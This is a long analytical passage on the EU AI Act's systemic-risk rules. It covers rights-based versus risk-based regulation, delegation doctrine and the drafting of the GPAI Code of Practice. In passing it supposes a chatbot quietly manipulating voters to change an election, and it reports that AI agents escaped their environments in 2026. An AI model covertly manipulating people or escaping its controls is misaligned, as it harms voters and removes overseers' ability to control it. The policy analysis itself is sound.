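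Rights law also handles harm badly when each victim suffers only a little. In an election with 10 million voters that one side would win by 60,000 votes, a chatbot could change the result by quietly persuading 30,001 of that side's voters to switch, or 0.3% of the electorate. Probably none of them could prove that the chatbot changed their mind. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) reports the argument that subtle manipulation could alter an election "without violating individual rights". That seems too strong, since a voter has a right to a fair election as well as to an unmanipulated mind. But an association could bring this case much more easily than any one voter could, as was true for the Swiss women.

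The taxonomy treats concentration of power as a separate category and mentions military, economic and political power in the hands of those who control AI. Digital-rights groups have long complained about the power of large technology companies, and rights exist largely to limit what the powerful can do to everyone else. People concerned with AI safety also worry about governments replacing their staff with AI. Governments have always needed soldiers, police and clerks, who sometimes refuse unlawful orders. A leader who could replace 100,000 of them with obedient models would have fewer people to persuade. The catastrophe in this case would come from one person having perfect control of the AI. Recital 110 doesn't mention this danger by name, and if the models served only national security purposes, the Act's exclusion could also apply.

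### Two early studies of the whole category

In December 2024, seven months before the Code of Practice came out, two studies led by Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute treated systemic risk as a single field of research. For one of them, a taxonomy, Uuk and colleagues searched three academic databases and found 1,781 documents. After duplicates were removed, three researchers independently screened 1,452 titles and abstracts, and the team kept 86 papers. From these they drew 50 sources of systemic risk, such as biased training data, development races and the ability to modify pathogens, and 13 categories of it: control, democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security and warfare.

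This doesn't show that researchers see these dangers as one kind of thing. The search terms included "catastrophic risk", "existential risk" and "societal harm" as well as "systemic risk", so the search itself combined different kinds of danger. The list also separates fundamental rights from control, warfare and even discrimination, although non-discrimination is a fundamental right. Uuk and colleagues called it a first version, based on a rapid review, and did not judge how plausible any of the risks were. They add that systemic risks more often build up slowly, like climate change, than happen suddenly, which describes bias in recruitment better than the release of a virus.

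The second study, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024), surveyed 76 experts on 27 measures that AI companies could take to reduce systemic risks. The experts specialised in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democracy, CBRN or discrimination. They rated each measure against four groups of risk: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, CBRN, and harmful bias and discrimination. Loss of control was not one of the four, so the survey does not show which measures the experts expected to work against it.

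The table gives the share of experts who agreed, strongly or somewhat, that a measure would reduce the risk.

| Measure | CBRN | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and sharing of security information | 91% | 70% |
| Independent audits before release | 87% | 79% |
| Risk assessments before release | 86% | 78% |
| Model access for vetted outside researchers | 82% | 80% |
| Limits on a model's capabilities | 75% | 33% |
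| Advanced information security | 66% | 36% |
| Safety drills | 63% | 34% |
| Training the model to be harmless | 46% | 51% |

Measures that involved outsiders examining a model, or companies reporting what had gone wrong, scored well for both risks. An auditor can test for bias and for help with weapons during the same visit. The ratings diverged for measures that keep a dangerous ability away from people who might abuse it. Checking customers' identities, for example, got 70% for CBRN and just under 40% for discrimination. The gap makes sense because a biased model causes harm even when honest customers use it, and restricting access doesn't reduce the bias.

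These are the experts' opinions, and they rest on the generous assumptions that the law would require each measure, companies would carry it out well, and competent regulators would supervise them. Only 7.9% of the respondents worked in industry. Each percentage is a share of all 76 respondents, so specialists in bias were among those rating the defences against biological weapons.

Later work has collected more measures without settling which ones work. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* compiled a database and a draft taxonomy from 13 documents for people who want to reduce "systemic and catastrophic risks", wording that suggests the two are distinct. According to Computer Weekly, the second International AI Safety Report, which an international group of experts published in early 2026, found high uncertainty about which safeguards would be effective and little systematic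 data on how common or severe most AI harms are.

The report also groups AI risks differently from EU law. Its three groups, as listed in IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks recommends solutions*, are malicious use, which includes biological and chemical risks; malfunctions, which include loss of control; and systemic risks, such as effects on the labour market and on human autonomy. EU law treats biological weapons and loss of control as systemic risks, but the report puts them in the other two groups.

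## Whether a fundamental right can be managed as a risk

Describing discrimination as a risk creates the opposite problem from describing catastrophe as harm to rights, because risk managers expect some harm to remain. An aircraft maker, for example, estimates how often a part will fail and how many people would die, improves the part as far as is reasonable, and accepts the remaining danger. But each person holds a right individually, so someone whose right is violated can complain even if everyone else is treated well.

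Under Article 52(1) of the Charter, a limit on a right must be "provided for by law" and respect the right's "essence", so that something substantial is left of it. The limit must also be necessary and proportionate, and genuinely serve the general interest or protect other people's rights. Whoever limits the right has to justify doing so, and the article mentions no exception for minor limits. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary of the ruling in Amazon's case, the platform duties interfered with the company's freedom to conduct a business, but the interference had a basis in law, left the essence of the freedom intact and was justified.

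### A weapon and a hiring tool

The numbers in this example are invented. An AI company is about to release a model and has time to fix only one of two problems. The model gives useful help with biological weapons, which creates a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an epidemic that kills 5 million people in the EU. Recruitment tools built on the model also give women slightly lower scores than equally qualified men. This happens to 4 million women a year, and 20,000 of them miss an interview because of it.

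The expected number of deaths is 5 million ÷ 100,000, or 50 a year. To compare 50 deaths with 20,000 missed interviews, the company needs a common unit. Suppose its economist values a life at €4 million and an interview at €200. The weapons problem then costs €200 million a year and the bias €4 million, so the company should work on the weapons problem first.

That result depends on the probability of an epidemic, which nobody can measure because nobody has ever caused one this way. If the true chance is 1 in 10 million, the expected toll falls to half a death a year, or €2 million, and the company should address the bias first.

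The calculation also leaves out the other 3.98 million women, whose lower scores made no difference to whether they got an interview. Rights law also protects people in their position. In *Draehmpaehl* (1997), a man applied for a job that a German company had advertised for women. The Court of Justice accepted that even applicants who would have been rejected anyway should get compensation, though national law may cap it at three months' salary.

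A rights lawyer would say that the women have a claim to equal treatment, and that saving lives elsewhere doesn't cancel it. The people who might die in the epidemic also have a claim, because the state has to take reasonable steps to protect them. So both problems need fixing, but that doesn't help a company that can fix only one before the release.

The Charter binds the AI Office. If the Office tells the company to fix the weapons problem now and the bias in three months, it probably hasn't limited anyone's rights, since every authority has to deal with some problems before others. If it tells the company to leave the bias in permanently because weapons matter more, the decision would probably fail under Article 52(1). No law permits the unequal scores, and they aren't necessary for preventing an epidemic, because the company could hire more engineers. Ranking risks is therefore much easier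 to reconcile with fundamental rights when the ranking decides what to fix first than when it decides what never to fix.

Probability matters in rights law when a safety measure itself limits a right. If the company scanned every conversation for signs of weapons work, it would intrude on the privacy of millions of innocent users, and whether that was proportionate would depend partly on how likely and how serious the danger was. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court of Justice held that governments may not make telecoms companies keep everyone's traffic data to fight crime. They may require this for a limited time if the country faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable. A greater danger can justify a greater intrusion, but the government has to show that the danger exists.

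### The case against risk language

One objection is that talk of risk makes violations look tolerable. Under the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, a provider reduces the dangers and then judges whether the "residual risk" is acceptable. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) calls this "the idiom of product safety, not a bill of rights". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) had already criticised the draft Act's approach to acceptable risk, which was the same for threats to safety and to rights. If a brake fails once in 10 million uses, its maker wrongs nobody until it fails, and perhaps not even then if the maker was careful. An "acceptable" amount of sex discrimination is much harder to defend. Under the Code of Practice, GPAI providers make a similar judgement about systemic risks.

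*A risk to a right?*, an article about data-protection assessments, warns that merging the ideas of risk and right could change the meaning of both "into something hardly predictable". For example, a company might report that it has reduced the risk of discrimination from medium to low, and the regulator might read the report and take no further action. After a few years, everyone involved could come to think of a low rate of discrimination as compliance. The law would not have changed, and an employer still could not defend a biased rejection in court by pointing to the provider's risk report, but most cases never reach court.

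A second objection is that risk managers favour what they can measure. Grozdanovski and De Cooman's *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights* contrasts the draft AI Act with EU rules on health and the environment. Those rules deal with physical threats that scientists can measure, whereas violations of human rights "are difficult to quantify". Griffin gives an example from platforms. A standard metric might count how often moderation software wrongly deletes posts by different groups, but it would miss that a wrongful deletion does more damage to someone in a precarious financial position.

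Griffin also points out that assessments by individual companies can miss harm that the companies cause together. Most large platforms ban sexually explicit content. Each could argue that its ban protects children and only modestly restricts adults' free expression, but nobody has to assess what happens when adults can't discuss sex on any major platform. The same could happen with AI if every leading provider trained its models to avoid the same subject.

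Risks to fundamental rights can be easier to measure than catastrophic risks. A researcher can test a model for sex discrimination by giving it 10,000 CVs twice, once with men's names and once with women's, and comparing the scores. There is no comparable experiment for a permanent loss of human control.

Griffin's main concern is political. People disagree about what harms children online. Some blame particular posts, others blame addictive design, and some would count information about gay people as a danger. When a company calls one of these "the risk" and has experts measure it, the choice looks technical, even though some people gain from it and others lose. The company will also tend to choose risks that are cheap to fix. For example, it might present the software it already uses to keep ads away from unsuitable posts as a child-safety measure.

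Griffin criticises human rights arguments as well as risk management, because they too favour people who can afford specialists. Griffin is also wary of the obvious remedy, giving regulators more control. Officials can informally press platforms to suppress lawful speech, and this pressure is harder to challenge than a published law. Companies may not mind, since removing users' posts costs them less than redesigning the service.

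### The defence from data protection

Defenders of risk management argue that regulators don't have the staff to investigate everything, so they have to choose among cases, and a published ranking at least lets people dispute the choice. Prevention can also protect people whom lawsuits don't help. If one of the 4 million women in the example wins her case, she gets compensation, but the model may keep marking down the rest.

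Data-protection law has combined risks and rights for years. When lawmakers were negotiating the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection authorities complained that people were wrongly presenting the risk-based approach as an alternative to rights. Their joint statement, the Article 29 Working Party's *Statement on the role of a risk-based approach* (2014), proposed that people keep their rights, such as access to their data and correction of errors, "regardless of the level of the risks". The amount an organisation has to do to make sure it complies, such as documenting its work or carrying out an impact assessment, varies with the risk. A florist and a hospital both have to show people the data they hold on them, but only the hospital is likely to need an impact assessment.

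Companies liked this too. *The Role of Risk Management in Data Protection* (2014), from the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank supported by law-firm and corporate money, says that risk management "does not alter rights or obligations" and helps organisations decide what to do first. The regulators and the think tank had different interests, so their agreement is some evidence for this point.

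The GDPR's approach transfers only partly to the AI Act. The GDPR gives individuals rights and organisations duties, but the AI Act's rules on systemic risk contain only duties. They give a job applicant no right to see a provider's assessment or demand a correction. The fixed minimum has to come from other laws, mainly on equality and data protection, and under those the applicant usually has to turn to the employer rather than the company that trained the model. In *The EU AI Act*, Almada and Petit see a similar weakness in the Act as a whole, which combines product safety with fundamental rights and may deliver too little of either.

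Courts remain open, as the defenders say, but an applicant may lack the evidence to use them. Galina Meister, a Russian-born engineer, applied twice for the same job in Germany and never got an interview. In 2012 the Court of Justice held that EU law gave her no right to learn whether the employer had hired somebody else. The employer's silence could count as one sign of discrimination, and once there are enough signs, the employer has to prove that it did not discriminate. Someone rejected by a CV-ranking tool may not even suspect discrimination. The defence is therefore strongest if risk assessments uncover violations that people can then take to court, which requires companies or regulators to disclose those violations.

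### Who may decide what harms society

*Delegated Powers, Political Choices* (Palumbo, 2025) turns the complaint about political choices into a constitutional argument. If that argument is right, parts of the systemic-risk rules in both the Digital Services Act and the AI Act may be unlawful.

The Meroni doctrine, which limits what EU institutions may delegate, comes from the 1958 case *Meroni v High Authority*. The European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU, charged steelmakers a levy to subsidise imported scrap. Its executive had left two private-law bodies to run the scheme, and Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, contested its bill. The court ruled for Meroni. It held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers if courts can check their use against objective criteria, but not wide discretion, because the delegate's choices would then replace those of the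 institution that is supposed to be responsible.

Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, lawmakers can let the Commission supplement or amend only the "non-essential elements" of a law. From the case law on this article and on *Meroni*, Palumbo draws several signs that a choice is political and belongs to the legislature: it settles a controversial problem by balancing different interests, gives concrete form to a key objective, or lays the basis for serious interference with fundamental rights. In 2012 the Court of Justice annulled Council rules on patrols at the EU's sea borders for the last of these reasons. The rules let border guards seize ships and detain the people on board, and only the legislature could authorise that, regardless of how often the guards would use these powers.

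Palumbo then applies these signs to the choices that the systemic-risk rules leave to companies, such as what counts as harm to "society as a whole". Suppose a provider expects its new model to replace 500,000 office clerks within two years. Some voters would call that serious harm to society, and others progress. The provider may have to delay or restrict the model if it treats the job losses as harm, but it can release the model as planned if it treats them as progress. The Act doesn't specify which view is correct, and a judge would have no objective criterion for checking the provider's answer. The Commission can accept or reject that answer, so it makes a political choice too. Palumbo concludes that the arrangement "risks infringing core principles of EU primary law".

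This is a strong criticism of how the EU makes decisions. It is a weaker reason to strike down the law, partly because the bodies in *Meroni* exercised public power over other companies, while the AI Act gives a provider no new power over anyone. Providers already decided when to release their models and which questions the models should refuse, and before the Act they did so without Commission supervision. If the judges annulled the duty, providers would still make these decisions.

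Palumbo can answer that the law now pushes companies to restrict other people's rights. This is clearest on platforms, where a company may remove a lawful post to reduce a systemic risk. Model providers have no posts to remove, but the difference between them and platforms is shrinking. Peers (2026) reports in *Digital Services Act* that the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026. A chatbot that people use to look things up can keep lawful information from millions of them by refusing to discuss a subject.

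The Court of Justice has also become more willing to accept delegation. In 2014 it rejected the United Kingdom's challenge to an EU financial authority's power to ban short selling (betting that prices will fall) in emergencies. The court accepted that the power required difficult judgements, but upheld it because the law set conditions for its use and courts could review the result. The AI Act also sets some criteria, including the four conditions in its definition of systemic risk. These are probably specific enough for a judge to decide a dispute about AI help with weapons, but not one about how AI will affect office work.

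No EU court has yet ruled on the argument. Amazon's challenge relied on the company's own fundamental rights. The General Court ruled on a later challenge to the platform rules on 14 October 2026. InfoEUROPA's *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión* (2026) lists the issues in that case, which include legal certainty, equal treatment and the right to be heard, but not delegation. After losing, Amazon told European Newsroom that it would appeal, but a company generally can't introduce new grounds on appeal.

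A provider that wanted to test the argument would first need a Commission decision to challenge, such as a fine. It could then ask the judges to disregard the article the decision was based on, as Amazon tried to do. The judges would have to find that the duty to manage systemic risk transfers public power, that the Act's criteria are too vague for judicial review, that the resulting choices are political, and that no narrower interpretation could save the law. The last finding may be the hardest to obtain, because EU judges prefer to interpret legislation in a way that fits the treaties. They could decide, for instance, that "society as a whole" covers only harms comparable to the others in the definition. Palumbo's argument would have a better chance against a single decision than against the law itself, for instance if the Commission fined the provider in the example for taking the wrong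 view of unemployment.

### Acceptable levels of catastrophe

Companies and voters agree much more about epidemics than about the future of office work, because hardly anyone thinks a deadly epidemic is good. They can still disagree about how much risk of an epidemic to accept. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) calls deciding what level of risk is acceptable for society an "eminently political responsibility".

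EU judges took the same position two years later in a case about animal feed. The Council had banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers used to make animals grow faster, because resistant bacteria might spread to people. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had raised the alarm. Pfizer, the only producer, sued and lost. Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, explains that the judges required a thorough scientific assessment and would not have accepted a ban based on "mere conjecture". But they let public authorities decide how much risk was too much, because the scientists had no political responsibility and "scientific legitimacy is not a sufficient basis for the exercise of public authority".

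If independent scientists can't decide how much risk society should accept, an AI company that profits from releasing a model can hardly do so. Palumbo's objection therefore applies to catastrophic risk too, and in one respect more strongly than to discrimination. A company can learn a good deal from statutes and decades of rulings about when unequal treatment is unlawful, but nothing in the AI Act establishes whether a 1 in 100,000 chance of an epidemic is acceptable.

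Legislatures can set such limits. Dutch flood-protection law aims to ensure that by 2050, nobody living behind the main flood defences has more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of dying in a flood. In the invented example, the epidemic would kill about one in 90 of the EU's 450 million people, so each person's yearly chance of dying in it is about 1 in 9 million, far below the Dutch limit. Many people would still refuse to accept that risk, because 5 million deaths at once could do damage that the same number spread over centuries would not. Dutch guidelines for hazardous industrial sites allow for this by setting stricter limits for larger accidents, so an accident that could kill ten times as many people should be a hundred times less likely. Whether AI rules should include a similar allowance, and how large it should be, is also a political question.

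A numerical limit would also be hard to enforce for AI. The Dutch have centuries of flood records, whereas estimates of an AI-assisted epidemic could easily be wrong by a factor of 100, enough to reverse the company's priorities in the example. Lawmakers could instead specify tests for whether a model can help with weapons, and prohibit the release of any model that can unless it has specified safeguards. They would have to update the tests often, and a dangerous model might still be released. But Parliament and the Council would have decided what was too dangerous to release, and companies would only have to show that their models met the standard.

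## Who took part in drafting the Code of Practice, and what they wanted

The AI Act requires providers of top-tier models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it leaves out most of the practical detail, such as which risks to test for and who should run the tests. In EU product law, companies usually find such detail in harmonised standards, technical rules written by European standards bodies. *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the Act also relies heavily on these standards. But standards often take years to write, and the duties of general-purpose AI providers were due to start in August 2025, so lawmakers provided for a code of practice as a quicker substitute.

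Article 56 of the EU AI Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code. The code was supposed to identify, among other things, "the type and nature of the systemic risks", so its drafters had to settle some of what the definition in Article 3(65) had left open. Under the same article, the AI Office may invite providers "to participate in the drawing-up" of a code, while civil society, academics and other companies "may support the process".

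Signing the code is voluntary. In its call for participants, the European AI Office (2024) confirmed that providers could demonstrate compliance by "alternative adequate means". This gave the large AI companies a lot of leverage, because a code that none of them signed would have been nearly useless. But they also had a reason not to block it, because if an adequate code wasn't ready by 2 August 2025, the Commission could write common rules itself, and those would bind companies without their signature.

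### Four working groups and about 1,000 participants

The AI Office's call for participants ran from 30 July to 25 August 2024. A parallel consultation received almost 430 responses, and nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening meeting on 30 September, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). Participants could join any of four working groups. The first dealt with transparency and copyright. The other three, which together produced the safety chapter, dealt with risk assessment, technical safeguards and companies' internal governance.

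The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs to run the groups and write the text. They published drafts on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025, and the final version on 10 July 2025, more than two months late. After each draft, participants could comment in online meetings or in writing. The chairs received 354 written submissions on the first draft, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). There was no vote, and the chairs didn't need consensus, so they could keep a measure that most participants opposed.

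The published participation figures measure different things. The AI Office's farewell message, reproduced in CEPIC's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists more than 1,400 stakeholders, 18 meetings and 1,600 feedback responses. *Coded for Privileged Access*, a 2025 investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and Germany's LobbyControl, reports that the AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations. In CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, Laura Caroli, who helped write the Act as a European Parliament staffer, says industry made up roughly 20% of participants.

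Far fewer people worked on the list of risks than took part in the drafting overall. The working group on risk assessment received about 150 written responses to the second draft and 107 to the third.

### The nine who led the safety chapter

IEU Monitoring (2024) reproduces the Commission's biographies of the chairs and vice-chairs, on which most of this table is based.

| Working group | Name | Background |
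|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Matthias Samwald (chair) | Medical University of Vienna; AI for science and medicine |
| | Marta Ziosi | Oxford; standards for frontier AI, earlier research on algorithmic bias |
| | Alexander Zacherl | Systems designer; helped build teams at the UK AI Safety Institute, formerly at DeepMind |
| Technical safeguards | Yoshua Bengio (chair) | Université de Montréal; Turing Award for work on deep learning |
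| | Daniel Privitera | Head of the KIRA Center, a Berlin non-profit; lead writer of the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI |
| | Nitarshan Rajkumar | Doctoral researcher at Cambridge; co-founded the UK AI Safety Institute |
| Internal governance | Marietje Schaake (chair) | Stanford; member of the European Parliament from 2009 to 2019 |
| | Markus Anderljung | Centre for the Governance of AI; lead author of the 2023 paper that proposed a computing threshold for frontier models |
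| | Anka Reuel | Doctoral researcher at Stanford; technical AI governance |

The AI Office said it had looked for expertise, independence, geographical diversity and gender balance. Seven of the nine came from EU countries, though most worked at British or North American institutions. Before the announcement, three members of the European Parliament had questioned the timing of the selection and the leaders' international expertise, according to Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice*.

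People who wanted different things from the Code also described its leaders differently. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a lobby paper from early 2025, complained of overly prescriptive rules and described the working groups as "led by members of civil society", a loose description since most of the leaders were academics. Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*, called the leaders "nine experts in AI risk management" and thought their expertise was a major reason for the Code's success. Siméon Campos works in the same field as many of the leaders; he founded SaferAI, which rates AI companies' safety policies.

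The biographies suggest an imbalance. Zacherl, Bengio, Privitera, Rajkumar and Anderljung had all worked on the safety or regulation of the most advanced AI. Only Ziosi's biography mentions research on bias, and none of the nine came from an equality body, a data-protection authority or a human rights organisation. Céline Castets-Renard, a law professor who studies the effects of technology on human rights, was also a vice-chair, but for copyright.

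This supports only limited conclusions. Schaake had spent ten years in Parliament working on technology, trade and foreign policy, and a researcher who studies biological weapons can also think that discrimination belongs on the list. Rights organisations mostly aimed their public criticism at the text and the companies. In March 2025 a group of them wrote that they feared the chairs were "under huge pressure to minimise the Code to gain maximum sign up".

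### What rights-focused participants asked for

CDT Europe (2024), the Brussels office of the Center for Democracy and Technology, sent the chairs detailed comments on the first draft. The draft's list of systemic risks began with cyber offence and CBRN and ended with "large-scale illegal discrimination", an order CDT Europe called "backwards". It saw little evidence that current models made weapons or hacking much more dangerous than existing technology already did, and it found loss of control too vaguely defined to test for. But researchers had repeatedly documented bias in existing models. CDT Europe wanted the chairs either to rank the risks from least to most speculative or to make clear that the order meant nothing.

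CDT Europe also wanted to remove both adjectives from "large-scale illegal discrimination". Suppose a model gives worse advice to speakers of Sámi, a group of languages with around 10,000 speakers in the EU. A provider could argue that the harm isn't large-scale, although the right to equal treatment exists mainly to protect small minorities. As for "illegal", it is often unclear how equality law applies to a model, and the chairs hadn't limited the other risks to illegal conduct. CDT Europe proposed covering bias in any highly consequential decision, and asked the chairs to add child sexual abuse material, intimate images made without consent, invasions of privacy and mass surveillance.

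CDT Europe also worried about the effects of the safeguards, such as a filter against biological weapons blocking vaccine research or a rule against persuasion catching ordinary political campaigning. It gave a similar warning about a risk it wanted to add, saying that careless filters against sexual images could get in the way of sex education.

On publication, it mainly asked that providers give more information to the companies that build on their models. Under the draft, providers would give some details only to the AI Office, including test results and the methods for detecting bias in training data. The maker of a CV-ranking tool needs those details to judge whether the underlying model is suitable for recruitment.

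The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) wanted the list to include "fundamental rights violations at scale". It also wanted risk assessments before release for all GPAI models, not just the top tier. In its comments on the second draft, CAIDP asked for independent evaluation and for providers to publish their risk assessments. It counted 30 uses of phrases like "are encouraged" and asked for firm commitments instead. When the third draft made assessing most rights risks optional, CAIDP called this "UNACCEPTABLE".

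Other rights organisations focused on particular groups or harms. 5Rights Foundation, which works on children's rights, published the *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025), which objected that providers could withhold from other companies information about any optional risk they had decided not to assess. WITNESS (2025), which helps people use video to document human rights abuses, feared that the third draft would make it harder to detect AI-generated material and to establish whether content was authentic.

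Reporters Without Borders, a press-freedom organisation, wanted more attention to propaganda and deepfakes, while CDT Europe feared that companies trying to detect disinformation would suppress legitimate speech.

### What catastrophe-focused participants asked for

Caroli describes a second part of civil society as "effective altruists or long-termists", who wanted strict safety measures for the most advanced models and warned of existential risk. They disagreed most clearly with industry about outside evaluation. They wanted independent experts to assess every top-tier model before release, arguing that the risks were too serious for companies to check their own work. The second draft required outside assessment only in some cases and added that such an assessment did not amount to official pre-approval of a model.

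Campos's response to the final text shows SaferAI's priorities. AI companies had been choosing which dangers to cover in their safety policies, so one might test for persuasion and another might not. Campos wanted a minimum list that applied to all of them, and welcomed the Code's list of four risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Rights-focused participants also objected to companies choosing their own risks, but Campos was satisfied with a list that left out discrimination.

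Campos also wanted companies to describe the scenarios they feared and estimate how likely each was. For example, a company might estimate a 1% to 10% chance that somebody uses its model to kill more than 1,000 people. Outsiders could then dispute the reasoning, which is difficult when a company mentions only "bio threats". Campos expected governments to see these estimates but doubted that the public would, because companies would worry about the publicity.

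The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, was less happy with the result. Transformer's *What the EU code of practice actually requires* quotes its complaint that "providers got what they wanted", mainly discretion over how to apply the rules. During the drafting, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Commission was trying to be friendly to business but was "disproportionately benefiting Big Tech".

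### What the companies asked for

The large providers mostly wanted a shorter and more flexible Code. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach", and its chief lobbyist said the company wouldn't sign without significant changes. Several companies argued that compulsory outside assessment was unfeasible and went beyond the Act, which allows internal testing. They also wanted other kinds of scrutiny to count, such as rewards for people who report flaws after release. But Caroli notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that outside assessment should be mandatory.

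Google and Microsoft asked the drafters to move large-scale illegal discrimination to an optional category of risks. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained the companies' confidential papers and found that both had used identical wording. The companies may have cared more about copyright than about the list of risks. A participant from an AI governance non-profit told the investigators that the industry's resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright".

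Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, disagreed with both the large providers and the catastrophe-focused organisations. Its comments on the first draft, *EU AI Act* (2024), described the list of risks as too focused on "remote and speculative" dangers. Hugging Face considered CBRN risks remote and loss of control not clearly defined. It also thought persuasion depended so much on context that nobody could meaningfully test for it in a model alone.

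Hugging Face was more worried about accidents and other unintended harm. It suggested that AI-written code could cause a failure like the one in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers, including those of airlines and hospitals. It also pointed out that bias could compound if several public services relied on AI and each treated the same group badly. Recital 110 supports part of this argument, because its list puts major accidents and disruption of critical sectors before weapons.

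Hugging Face also argued that the draft favoured large, wealthy companies. The draft's categories resembled those in these companies' own safety policies. A volunteer project that publishes an open model can't develop private tests for loss of control as a company with hundreds of safety researchers can, and there is no agreed public test for it to use. Hugging Face therefore wanted independent researchers to study risks and safeguards, with providers supplying the information they needed. It also asked for more public documentation.

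This criticism was more persuasive in December 2024 than it is now. After agents escaped their environments in the summer of 2026, it is hard to dismiss every loss-of-control risk as speculative. The argument about cost has held up better because it doesn't depend on how likely the dangers are.

### Shared demands and joint letters

Both parts of civil society wanted people outside the companies to examine models, though CAIDP and the catastrophe-focused organisations worded the request differently. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society, supported both outside evaluation and the coverage of rights risks. Civil society groups also wanted more disclosure, but for different readers. CDT Europe wanted it for companies that build on a model, CAIDP for the public, and Campos for governments and other experts who could challenge a provider's assumptions.

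The participants disagreed about which risks providers should have to address. They also disagreed about the underlying question of what to do when evidence is scarce. CDT Europe argued that a provider with limited staff should work first on harms that researchers have already documented. People worried about catastrophe usually answer that such evidence would come too late. The dispute was partly about resources, so a longer list of risks couldn't settle it completely. A company could list both bias and biological weapons and still assign ten times as many staff to one of them.

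Some organisations nevertheless signed with both sides. CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), the March letter, objected that the third draft made rights risks optional. Its signatories included 5Rights, the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 and the Ada Lovelace Institute, as well as two organisations that work largely on advanced AI, The Future Society and the think tank Pour Demain. The Future of Life Institute and SaferAI did not sign.

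In December, CDT Europe had wanted the chairs to give speculative dangers less priority. The signatories of the joint letter didn't repeat that demand. They asked only for rights and child-protection risks to be added to the compulsory list, which both groups could accept. They also shared an interest in outside evaluation, which would be less useful if evaluators could examine only the risks a provider had chosen.

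A second letter, sent to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen on 25 June 2025, combined the two concerns more directly. Its more than 40 signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, the economist Daron Acemoglu and CAIDP. CADE's *European Commission faces pressure as deadline nears for AI Code of Practice* reports that they objected to making assessments of fundamental rights optional. CAIDP's *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code* quotes their other complaint, that major providers had "drastically scaled back transparency and the rigour of safety-testing". Hinton is one of the best-known people warning about loss of control, so the letter is good evidence that the two concerns can support the same demands.

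### Complaints about speed and access

Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that even some people who praised the openness of the process thought its speed and the technical knowledge it required kept others out. The chairs published the second draft six days before Christmas and asked for written comments by 15 January. The third draft arrived about three weeks late and, participants said, without notice. Corporate Europe Observatory found that the deadline for requesting a speaking slot sometimes passed before participants had seen the document under discussion. Many civil society organisations had only one or two people to follow the process.

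Participants also found it hard to speak. They submitted questions in advance through an online platform, where others could vote on the questions, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. Dinah van der Geest of ARTICLE 19 said participants could otherwise respond only with emojis. These limits made it difficult to follow up an evasive answer, though some were unavoidable in a meeting with hundreds of people. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants and didn't get one, so she wrote down names from the screen to find possible allies.

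Providers had their own workshops with the chairs, more than ten by Campos's count. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, 15 US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, made up nearly half of those invited. The European Commission had promised to give all participants the minutes, but sources told the investigators that these never arrived. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when, van der Geest said, officials told them that only minor changes were still possible.

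Near the end of the process, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) accused the Commission of again giving a few leading US companies privileged access. By then, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl had also raised possible conflicts of interest among the consultants supporting the AI Office. One of them, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties were "not illegal" but could be a political problem. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reports that the two groups took their concerns to the European Ombudswoman in June 2025, saying the Commission had failed to respond.

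Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier rejected the charge of favouritism, saying that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunities "through the same channels" (Kroet 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The second claim is hard to reconcile with the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page, which describes dedicated workshops for providers in addition to the general meetings.

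The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) gives a better defence of the separate meetings, explaining that providers are the Code's main addressees. Article 56 gives them a more direct role than it gives civil society, and they know the most about their models. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, because the Act didn't require the AI Office to include civil society at all. These are good reasons to hold some separate meetings, but not to withhold the minutes.

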